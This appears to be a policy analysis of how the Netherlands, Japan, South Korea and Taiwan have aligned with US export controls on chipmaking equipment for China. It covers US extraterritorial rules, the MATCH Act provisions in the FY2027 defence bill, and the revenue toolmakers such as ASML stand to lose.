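The Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States in late January 2023 to adopt their own export controls. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed to CSIS that it included commitments by the allies to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to stop their firms from selling substitutes for the tools that American firms could no longer sell.

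CSIS inferred the rest from the American rules, Dutch law and the strengths of each country's firms. It expected the allies to restrict immersion machines as well as EUV, probably along with lithography components, and to treat Chinese-owned fabs more strictly than foreign-owned ones.

It is less clear what the allies received in return. The United States had already accepted losses for its own toolmakers. In December 2022 it had also put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. The listing made it harder for a potential competitor of ASML and Nikon to buy American parts, and CSIS thinks it probably helped win Dutch and Japanese support.

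Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023. It covers 11 types of deposition tool, four of lithography, three of etching, three of cleaning, and one each of heat treatment and inspection. Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in several of these markets, so the list did much to stop Japanese firms from selling substitutes for advanced American tools. Exporters need an individual licence from Japan's trade ministry to ship these tools to China, but can use simpler procedures for 42 friendlier countries and territories.

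The Dutch rule followed on 1 September. An exporter must apply to Dutch Customs before sending a listed tool outside the EU, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) lets the government attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. At the end of 2023 the government partly revoked a licence for two of ASML's newest immersion models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

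The Dutch rule was narrower than CSIS had expected, because it covered only ASML's newer immersion machines. Chinese fabs responded by buying the older ones. The table combines the dates of the Dutch requirements with order data and technical assessments from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

| ASML machines | Most advanced chips they can make | Dutch licence required | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
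| EUV | Below 5 nm | Since before 2019 | None |
| Newer immersion models (NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) | 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, probably at reduced yields | Since September 2023 | Orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024 |
| Older immersion models (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | 7 nm | Since September 2024 | Orders for the 1980i nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024 |

### How the allies kept their own licensing

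In October 2023 the United States began to require a licence to ship the older immersion models to advanced Chinese fabs, so ASML had to ask Washington for permission to ship some machines from the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government added these models to its own list, and ASML applied to The Hague instead.

ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances, TRT World reports. The change mattered to the Dutch government because it could now decide these applications itself. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands quotes Reinette Klever, the trade minister at the time, as saying that she had made the decision "for reasons of security".

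The Dutch government has extended its list twice more. From April 2025 exporters also needed a licence for some measuring and inspection equipment, though *Klever* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) describes the addition as very limited. In November 2025 the government replaced the list again and repealed a separate set of national controls on dual-use goods (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). The repeal was probably meant to remove duplicate controls, since the EU had just added many such items to its common list.

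The United States offered its allies a similar exchange on a larger scale in December 2024. BIS extended its licensing to many foreign-made tools bound for certain Chinese fabs, including tools that American, Dutch and Japanese companies make at subsidiaries in third countries. It exempted tools exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted countrywide controls on advanced tools after American diplomacy. Their firms therefore did not need an American licence on top of a national one for tools shipped from home. ASM International gained less because it makes many of its tools in Singapore, which was not exempt.

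The exemption did not require the allies to refuse the same buyers as the United States. By late 2025 the US had countrywide controls on more than three dozen types of tool needed only for advanced chips, and the Select Committee considers the Dutch and Japanese countrywide controls similar. The committee found much less agreement on which companies to refuse.

### South Korea's fabs and Taiwan's list

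South Korea has bargained mainly over its companies' fabs in China. Samsung makes flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian. Without American tools and parts, these fabs would gradually fall behind. In October 2022, BIS granted one-year authorisations that let the companies keep buying these tools and parts.

In October 2023 BIS replaced those authorisations with "validated end-user" status for both companies. The status had no expiry date and let suppliers ship approved items to the named fabs without a separate licence for each order. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the status on 31 December. It said it intended to grant licences for running the companies' existing fabs, but not for expanding or upgrading them. It then approved annual licences for 2026.

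The companies have kept their Chinese fabs running, but they now depend on an annual US decision. The South Korean government has not had to adopt a China-wide control on tools in return. It also did not receive the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan received in December 2024, so Korean toolmakers need American licences for some sales to listed Chinese fabs. The December 2024 rules also required licences for sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. This requirement affects far more Korean revenue than the controls on tools do.

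Taiwan aligned with Washington sooner, announcing that it would support enforcement of the October 2022 rules, including their application to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC's fab in Nanjing received a one-year authorisation and later validated end-user status. BIS ended that status on the same day as the Korean companies' and, as it did for them, replaced it with an annual licence.

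Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, eight months after researchers found a component made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. Taiwan now restricts sales to both companies but is not among the 33 exempt countries, so its toolmakers may need permission from both Taipei and Washington.

### Buyers that American firms could not supply

The Select Committee asked the five largest toolmakers for their sales to Chinese companies that were on at least one of three US government lists at the time of sale. The three American toolmakers' combined sales to these companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled, and by 2024 each sold more to these companies than the three American firms combined.

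One of these buyers was PXW, a fab in Huawei's network that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2022. PXW was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron between 2022 and 2024, but not of any American toolmaker. The committee did not examine whether the two companies had broken Dutch or Japanese law, and it found no breach. In most cases, neither company needed an American licence.

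These figures overstate how far the allies undercut American controls. Only the Entity List requires sellers to get a licence. The other two lists restrict investment or identify companies with military links, so American firms could legally sell to some of the buyers without a licence. ASML also has no American competitor in lithography, so most of its sales did not displace American ones. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence of undercutting because it competes directly with Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA.

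American licensing was not always strict either. BIS presumed denial for only some tools going to SMIC. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. A second toolmaker applied for 66 over a similar period, and BIS approved 39 and denied five. The tools were probably for mature chips, but the approvals weakened the American case for asking allies to refuse SMIC altogether.

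The difference between allied and American firms may have narrowed since. The Netherlands and Japan have adopted some restrictions on particular buyers, and ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell in early 2025. The committee had only a few months of data, so it could not tell whether the decline would last. The decline may have reflected only the timing of orders.

### Older immersion machines, servicing and components

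Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send the older immersion machines anywhere outside the EU. The American rules require a licence when the machine is going to an advanced fab. The Select Committee's report describes these machines as restricted only for certain buyers in China, which is true of the American rules but not the Dutch ones. The remaining difference is in how officials decide applications, because the Dutch have no published presumption of denial.

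It is hard to tell how strictly Dutch officials have reviewed licence applications, because the text of the rule doesn't show how many they approve. China received 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, but the Dutch requirement applied for less than four months of 2024. CSIS pointed out in 2023 that the Dutch government could change how it reviews applications without announcing it.

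The committee wants presumptive denial for the older machines throughout China. It would also apply the same policy to every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in all advanced fabs and many mature ones. If the allies declined to join, it would use American law to control their tools. Since the United States has not adopted such a rule for its own firms, the allies cannot close this gap just by copying current American policy.

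The rules differ more clearly on servicing, which no ally restricts as broadly as the United States does. ASML, which has a repair centre in Beijing, applied in 2023 and 2024 for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. But most of ASML's exports leave from the Netherlands and do not need BIS approval, so the two fabs may still have received repairs.

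Even the committee suggests that BIS could license some servicing, if it is needed to protect the integrity of controlled machines, such as some lithography scanners. A supplier that keeps sending engineers into a fab may also learn where its machines are and how the fab uses them.

Rules on components are harder to compare because no government has a settled list of the ones that matter. American controls cover parts for Chinese toolmakers, while the January 2023 understanding reportedly left them out. CSIS nevertheless thought SMEE would struggle without foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. The Select Committee's report says toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. The committee wants BIS to ask the industry which parts are critical and update the list every year. The allies, especially Germany, would need this information too.

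### Why Dutch and Japanese rules are narrower

The Dutch government says it shares American concerns about China's access to advanced chipmaking tools but prefers more limited controls. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told the Dutch parliament in May that the Dutch approach was "surgical" and based on specific risks to national security. He said that EU law requires officials to treat countries neutrally and judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. In practice the policy is not neutral for EUV machines, which the Netherlands has refused to let go to China for seven years.

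Dutch ministers also worry about the supply of ordinary chips. The Dutch government's announcement of the 2023 rule, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), quotes the minister as saying that she had drafted it precisely to avoid "unnecessary disruption to the global manufacture of chips". This concern has grown since. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, suggests that ending the maintenance of ASML's machines in China could disrupt chip production in a similar way. The comparison is stronger for fabs that make ordinary chips for export than for those that make Huawei's AI processors.

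Commercial interests also play a part. In a second set of answers in June, Sjoerdsma (2026) warned that broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable, but said that national security took priority over other considerations in export control. He preferred to negotiate through multilateral bodies, which he said helped give companies a level playing field. American toolmakers also object to unequal rules, but they want the allies to tighten theirs.

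Japan has also avoided naming China as a target. When the government announced its controls in March 2023, the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said it had no particular country in mind. Japan has economic reasons to limit its controls, largely separate from how dangerous it considers a Chinese fab. Its toolmakers sell more to China than to any other market, and its manufacturers need Chinese minerals. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly feared that China would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

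The American rules also allow a lot of trade. In 2022 the US government exempted most equipment for mature chips so that Chinese fabs could go on making them. The Dutch and Japanese governments set different limits, partly because their firms sell different tools. If the Dutch government refused all exports of immersion machines to China, mature Chinese fabs would lose access to them, but American firms would lose no sales because they do not make these machines.

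### Pax Silica and the position in December 2026

The allies have since signed broader agreements, but none sets a common licensing policy for chipmaking tools. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the United States and the EU promised to cooperate on export controls without saying which goods either would refuse to sell to China.

Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan and South Korea joined, while Taiwan expressed support. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government's policy as it is. The declaration does not list tools or restricted buyers, or set a rule for reviewing licence applications. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described it as non-binding,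 and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says it introduces no new semiconductor policies.

The Netherlands attended the first Pax Silica summit but signed only on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. Sjoerdsma said it was crucial to join in coordination with European partners. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) emphasises secure supplies, investment and Dutch jobs. According to Gore-Langton, the cabinet also hoped that showing it was a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

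The disagreement over tools continued after the signing. Days earlier, the company had rejected an American allegation that China had obtained one of its top machines despite the controls. Nobody has published evidence for the claim. Sjoerdsma used the same trip to lobby against the MATCH Act. Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* quotes him objecting to "cooperation by force". Quell reports that in November he told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing in case the bill passed.

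## How US law reaches allied firms, and the MATCH Act

ASML assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron makes most of its tools in Japan, so both can fill Chinese orders without the goods entering the United States. The US government claims the power to stop these sales because the machines contain American parts or depend on American technology, but it has mostly not used that power on tools shipped from the two companies' home countries. The MATCH Act would require it to do so unless the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted matching controls within months.

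### How a Dutch scanner falls under US law

Suppose a Chinese memory maker orders an immersion scanner from ASML. The de minimis rule concerns the American parts and software inside the machine:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished machine

American content counts as controlled if it would need a licence to go to China on its own. For most goods bound for China, US law applies once controlled American content exceeds 25% of the item's value. If a scanner costs $90 million and contains $12 million (an invented figure) of such content, the share is about 13% and the rule does not cover it.

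BIS can lower the threshold. In October 2023 it set the threshold to zero for older immersion models going to an advanced fab, so any controlled American part brought the machine under US rules. It made an exception for machines shipped from a country that had the same model on its own control list. ASML could therefore go back to applying to the Dutch government for licenses once that government listed these models in September 2024.

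The foreign direct product rule can apply even if a product has no American parts. It covers goods that a foreign company makes directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. The rule has several versions, and each requires a product to meet two tests, one based on how it was made and the other on where it is going or who is buying it.

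In 2020, BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. A processor that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's design might contain no American parts, so the de minimis rule would not cover it. The new rule covered it because TSMC made it with American etching, deposition and inspection tools. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September.

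In December 2024 BIS applied the same idea to chipmaking tools. Under the new versions, a tool can qualify if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. Nearly every fab in the world uses some American equipment, so nearly every modern tool qualifies. The limits come from the other test, which depends on the type of tool and where it is going. One version covers certain advanced tools going anywhere in China, and another covers a longer list of tools going to named Chinese fabs.

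Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales escape these rules only because BIS exempted tools exported from 33 countries. BIS could withdraw that exemption by amending its own regulations. The MATCH Act therefore relies on powers the United States already claims, but it would remove officials' discretion not to use them.

### Withholding American parts

A Dutch minister may reject the claim that US law governs a machine in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, but would find it harder to object to US controls on parts leaving the United States. BIS could allow an American supplier to ship light sources or power generators to ASML on condition that they do not go into machines for certain Chinese fabs. If ASML broke the condition, BIS could block further shipments.

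This threat extends well beyond ASML's sales to China, because its scanners for TSMC, Samsung and Intel use the same kinds of part. The threat is also hard to carry out for that reason, since a long interruption would delay new fabs in Arizona as well as in Taiwan. BIS would therefore probably prefer licence conditions and fines to a complete cut-off. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a sale, which could reach $180 million for one immersion scanner.

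The US can also reach allied firms through General Prohibition 10, a clause in its export regulations. It forbids people to sell, move, finance or service an item if they know that someone has broken US export rules with it or is about to. In May 2025 BIS cited the clause when it warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend processors, which it said Huawei had probably developed or produced in breach of US rules. The clause could also bar an engineer from repairing a scanner that a fab had obtained illegally. It applies less clearly to the many scanners that ASML sold to China lawfully, unless a fab's later use of the machine broke a US rule.

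### Checking who a foundry's customers are

The Huawei rule failed in the Sophgo case because TSMC did not know it was making components for Huawei. In November 2024 BIS reportedly sent TSMC a letter requiring licences for AI chips at 7 nanometres or below for Chinese customers. An "is-informed" letter like this immediately binds the company that receives it, without a published rule. Other foundries remained free to take the same orders.

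BIS followed with a general rule in January 2025 and put Sophgo on the Entity List. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes at 16 nanometres or below is an AI processor that needs a licence. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer meets certain vetting conditions. Otherwise the foundry, or a packaging company that BIS trusts, has to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

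A customer can lie about what a chip is for, but a foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die. BIS counts the transistors in the finished package so that customers can't avoid the rule by ordering several small dies and joining them later, but this works only if whoever does the packaging reports honestly.

Enforcement may be weaker than the written rules suggest. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era control meant to make chipmakers check their customers adequately.

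Even a foundry that checks every customer cannot control who later uses its chips over the internet. The US government announced controls on remote access in November 2026, and the annual defence bill now before Congress would also write into law a licensing requirement for remote access above a certain amount of computing power.

### What the MATCH Act would require

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Because Congress cannot give orders to the Dutch or Japanese governments, the Act directs American agencies, mainly BIS and the State Department. The most complete late version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed adding to the defence bill in June.

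Under the June text, the agencies would start negotiating with allied suppliers as soon as the Act became law. They would have 90 days to identify the tools and fabs that warrant controls, in consultation with allies. By day 120 they would tell Congress which allies had not agreed and what further incentives might persuade them. By day 240 they would either certify that every allied supplier had adopted the required controls or name those that had not. The United States would then extend its own controls to exports from the countries named.

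#### Which tools

"Key chokepoint" equipment means a tool or component that no country of concern produces "in high volume and with capabilities comparable" to American and allied products. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add others. ASML's immersion scanners would still meet this definition if China had only a handful of its own in factory trials. But if a Chinese etching tool that fabs already buy in quantity performs as well as its American and allied rivals, those rivals might no longer qualify.

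The definition also sets a minimum list based on entries in the US control list. It disregards a threshold in one entry, apparently so that immersion scanners count regardless of how precisely they align one layer with the next. The agencies must also consider electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers and some radio-frequency equipment. If they leave one of these out, they must explain why and certify that they have no information suggesting it belongs on the list.

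#### Which fabs

The June text covers any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. It also covers facilities belonging to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC if US end-user or end-use controls already applied to those companies on 1 January 2026. That provision cites the January 2025 foundry rule, probably because the rule also changed the definition of advanced memory, which matters for CXMT. The text also covers every Chinese toolmaker, which would close the gap that Kevin Wolf described in 2023.

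For these facilities, the controls would apply to any item that US law can reach, not only chipmaking tools. That would include foreign goods with any controlled American content and foreign goods containing chips made with US technology. Read literally, the controls could cover an office printer. Officials could presumably grant licences for printers, but suppliers would have to apply for them.

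#### What "countrywide" means

Controls on the chokepoint tools would apply regardless of the buyer. The bill defines "countrywide controls" as a licence requirement for any destination in a country of concern, together with a presumption of denial. An ally that required licences for immersion scanners but decided each application on its facts would not meet the definition unless its decisions had "the same practical effect".

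Servicing these tools would also need a licence. The definition covers both remote and on-site work, including software updates, training and maintenance advice.

The controls would exempt any fab that existed when the Act became law, as long as its owner and ultimate parent had their headquarters outside the countries of concern. The existing fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China should qualify, but any new ones these companies built there would not. The companies would still need the annual US licences they now depend on, and BIS could use those licences to prevent upgrades.

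#### Rewards, penalties and the way out

An ally that matched the controls would keep some discretion, because it would still decide its own firms' license applications, though under a presumption of denial. If an ally did not match them, it would lose that discretion, and the bill would require the Commerce Department to prohibit sales to the covered fabs. BIS would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties for violating them.

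The United States could lift its controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own. Under the June text, such weakening can occur through "licensing administration policies or practices", so an ally could not keep a strict rule on paper while approving most applications.

The Commerce Secretary could extend the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies were taking verifiable steps towards compliance. The extension could not put American companies at a disadvantage to allied ones. Under another clause, the Act should not be read as directing the agencies to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. Both provisions would protect Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, which have complained since 2022 about losing orders to foreign rivals. All of it would expire after five years.

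### From the April bill to the defence bill

Within weeks of the original *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a softer replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | Original bill, April | Committee version, April | House amendment, June |
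|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list tools and fabs | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Who must approve the extension | BIS and State, with Defense and Energy concurring | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy concurring | Commerce, in coordination with the other three |
| Sales to covered fabs | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
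| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with denial | Licence | Licence |
| Benchmark for Chinese tools | Global market leader's product, at enactment | Global market leader's product | American and allied products |

The change on servicing is smaller than it looks, because both later versions require officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications under the same standard, which seems to mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

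The change in benchmark could matter more over time. The original bill fixed the comparison at the date of enactment, so a tool might have stayed on the list after Chinese firms caught up. The later versions drop that date and require a yearly review, so tools that China can make for itself could be removed.

The committee version also shortened the list of covered facilities. The original bill named Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong. It also covered any facility that certain Chinese companies had ever owned, and the facilities of any company that had a joint development agreement with them. It did not require all these facilities to be in China, so it might have covered a foreign chipmaker that had helped a Chinese firm develop a tool. The committee version removed these provisions.

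On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill based on its own June draft and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out the same day. *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two drafts contain the same language on export controls.

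The deadline for allies is back to 150 days. Stan reports that licences for servicing, the exemption for foreign-owned fabs and the five-year expiry all remain. In South Korea, 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) says that the bill names ASML's immersion DUV machines and advanced tools for hybrid and thermocompression bonding. Bonding tools join dies in a stack, so controls on them would affect China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory. Neither of the House's earlier lists mentioned bonding.

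McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, considers the new text weaker than the original. But he told Reuters it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

The defence bill also includes two measures on finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would require BIS to refuse licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies, and would freeze the performance limit for 18 months. For less powerful controlled chips, it would write into law a limit on sales to China like the one BIS set in January. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to start requiring proof, such as audits or location checks, that exported chips have not been smuggled.

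A scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China increased support for all three measures. US prosecutors allege that a Chinese executive working for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, conspired to divert servers containing the chips. Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denied sharing sensitive information. The MATCH Act is part of the same bill, although it would not have prevented such a diversion.

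As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text of the defence bill. The House could vote that week, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the MATCH Act has a much better chance of becoming law as part of one than it had alone.

### Objections and possible counter-measures

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister, Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. They mainly object to one country setting another's export policy, and ABC News reports that other European governments support them on this. The Dutch government has made less of a case for letting ASML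 continue to service scanners in fabs that make Huawei's processors.

ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, Stan reports. The company has a direct interest, since it could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But the warning is plausible. When the three measures were heading into the defence bill in July, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). China has also copied the American method, announcing in October 2025 that foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value would need a Chinese licence, though it later suspended the rule.

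Japan is in much the same legal position as the Netherlands, because Tokyo Electron's tools also depend on American technology. Japan may be more exposed to retaliation, given the threats Chinese officials reportedly made in 2024 over sales and servicing.

The European Union has two laws it could use in response. Its blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws on a list, and the European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act. The EU used the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the United States. ASML, which makes light sources in California and sells scanners to Intel, would be in the same position. The EU's anti-coercion law of 2023 targets the foreign government instead, allowing tariffs or limits on public contracts when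 a country uses trade pressure to change European policy. Using it requires broad support among member states, some of which may not want a trade dispute over Chinese fabs.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the view among the bill's supporters in Congress that the United States adopted stricter rules first and has given its allies enough time to follow. American toolmakers have been unable to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs since 2022, while ASML and Tokyo Electron have continued to do so. Baumgartner says the Act would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China.

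The claim that voluntary alignment has stalled is fair for servicing and the treatment of named buyers, but less so for lists of controlled tools, which the Netherlands has extended several times since 2023. The United States has not substantively updated its own controls on chips and tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and has meanwhile eased its policy on the H200. Allied governments can reasonably ask why they should accept a deadline from a country that has both tightened and loosened its own policy.

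### Whether the threat makes agreement likelier

If Washington carried out the threat, ASML would lose the restricted sales whether or not the Dutch government adopted matching rules. The Dutch government would then have little reason to undercut an American refusal, and its remaining choice would be whether to decide the licence applications itself or leave them to Washington. It faced the same choice over older immersion scanners in 2024, and added them to its own export control list so that it would make the decisions.

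That exchange, like the exemption BIS offered in December 2024, let allies keep their own review policies, but the MATCH Act is meant to change them. A public presumption of denial for China would conflict with the Dutch policy of neutrality between countries. If the phrase "same practical effect" remains in the final law, it offers a compromise that would let both governments say they had not given way. The Netherlands could keep its case-by-case procedure and refuse nearly every license to export immersion scanners to China, as it does with EUV machines.

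The 150-day deadline makes this harder, because the Dutch government needed about six months in 2023 to get from announcing its first tool controls to enforcing them. If the president signs the bill at the end of December, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027. A longer deadline would give diplomats more time, but it would also give Chinese fabs more time to stockpile. The June text's conditions for an extension reflect this risk.

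A statute might reassure allies in one respect, because it would stop a president from trading the controls away at will. ChinaTalk compares the Act to the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, in which Congress limited trade concessions to the Soviet Union while the White House was seeking better relations. But ChinaTalk also notes that an administration could still bargain over how strictly it enforced the Act. The Act's five-year expiry also limits the reassurance.

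The best-known precedent for forcing allies to comply went badly. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to fail this way because it follows years of negotiation and threatens particular companies' sales rather than Europe's energy supply. It also says the Dutch and Japanese governments have implicitly accepted the use of US law to stop the smuggling of banned tools through third countries. This is weaker evidence, because a government may welcome help against smuggling and still object to American rules on exports from its own territory.

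Allied companies could also respond by removing American content from their products, but how much this would help depends on the threshold. Under a 25% de minimis rule, a toolmaker just above the limit can escape the controls by replacing a few American parts. Under a zero threshold, it would have to replace all of them, and even then the foreign direct product rule can reach the machine if it contains a chip made with American equipment. The fabs most likely to do without such equipment are Chinese.

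European satellite makers have tried something similar. In the 2000s, Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites free of parts covered by US arms export rules, which allowed Chinese rockets to launch them. It gave up the claim in 2013 after learning that some components from an American supplier had been subject to those rules all along. A lithography scanner has far more parts than a satellite, and ASML depends on customers who use American tools, so it is unlikely to make a scanner without American content for many years.

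Companies have a more realistic reason to replace parts that Washington could withhold, which is to limit the damage if it does. ASML's DUV light sources come from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary, but Japan's Gigaphoton also makes them. Adding a second supplier would not free a scanner from US jurisdiction, but it would give ASML another source if Washington blocked Cymer's exports. For the same reason, a Dutch or Japanese engineer might choose a Japanese power generator for a new tool, so American component makers could lose orders even if no ally defied the Act.

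## What firms and allied economies lose when Chinese sales stop

If allied governments presumptively denied licenses to export chipmaking tools to China, whether by choice or under the MATCH Act, their toolmakers would lose orders from their largest market. The cost depends on how much of that trade the rules block and whether other customers buy the machines instead. In 2026, with chipmakers short of equipment for AI, ASML could probably sell elsewhere much of what it could no longer ship to China. Firms that sell tools for older kinds of chips would find this harder.

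### How much the toolmakers sell to China

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, or 39% of their revenue. The table shows that total alongside ASML's figures.

| Firms | Period | China's share of revenue | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2022 | 25% | $23 billion |
| All five | 2024 | 39% | $38 billion |
| Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron together | 2024 | About 40% | About $27 billion |
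| ASML | 2024 | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| ASML | 2025 | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| ASML | Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | €2.7 billion |
| ASML | 2026 (forecast) | About 20% | About €8.9 billion |

The 2022 figures are calculated from the committee's growth rates. The row for the other four firms is the total minus ASML's Chinese sales, converted at $1.08 to the euro. It is approximate because the firms' financial years end in different months. ASML's quarterly figures come from Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), and ASML's forecast of a 20% Chinese share comes from a July interview with its executives (ASML, 2026).

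China's share of ASML's sales has fallen by almost half since 2024, mostly because sales elsewhere have grown. ASML's sales in China have fallen by only about 13%. Its sales outside China should rise by about €12 billion in 2026, more than its total sales in China. If it sold nothing to China that year and its other sales rose as expected, its revenue would still exceed the €32.7 billion it earned in 2025.

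Press reports often give higher figures for China. The Edge Singapore put China's share of ASML's sales of new machines at 42% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the second. These percentages exclude repairs and upgrades, which brought in a quarter of ASML's revenue that year. They also swing widely, because ASML sells only a few hundred lithography machines a year and a few large deliveries can change the quarterly result.

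The trade is far larger than when Khan assessed the cost of controls in 2021. He forecast that refusing tools for chips at 28 nanometres or below would affect $7.5 billion of Chinese purchases that year. The five firms' total Chinese sales in 2024 were five times as large, though that total includes tools for older chips, which his forecast excluded. Profit on each sale has grown too. ASML's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making and servicing its products, was 51.3% in 2024, and the company expects about 56% for 2026.

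### Stockpiling and lasting demand

Chinese fabs made some of these purchases early because they feared new controls. If a fab buys a machine in 2024 that it won't need until 2027, the supplier gains a sale in 2024 but loses one in 2027. Estimates that treat the peak year as normal will therefore overstate the cost of a ban.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives early buying as the most likely reason toolmakers' Chinese sales kept growing as controls tightened. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM International told investors to expect lower Chinese purchases because customers were struggling to absorb what they had already bought. A month later, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking". Some machines had apparently still not been installed.

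If the whole increase since 2022 was stockpiling, lasting Chinese demand for the five firms' products would be about $23 billion a year rather than $38 billion. The $23 billion figure is probably too low, because China was building new fabs throughout and its share of global equipment purchases had been growing for more than a decade.

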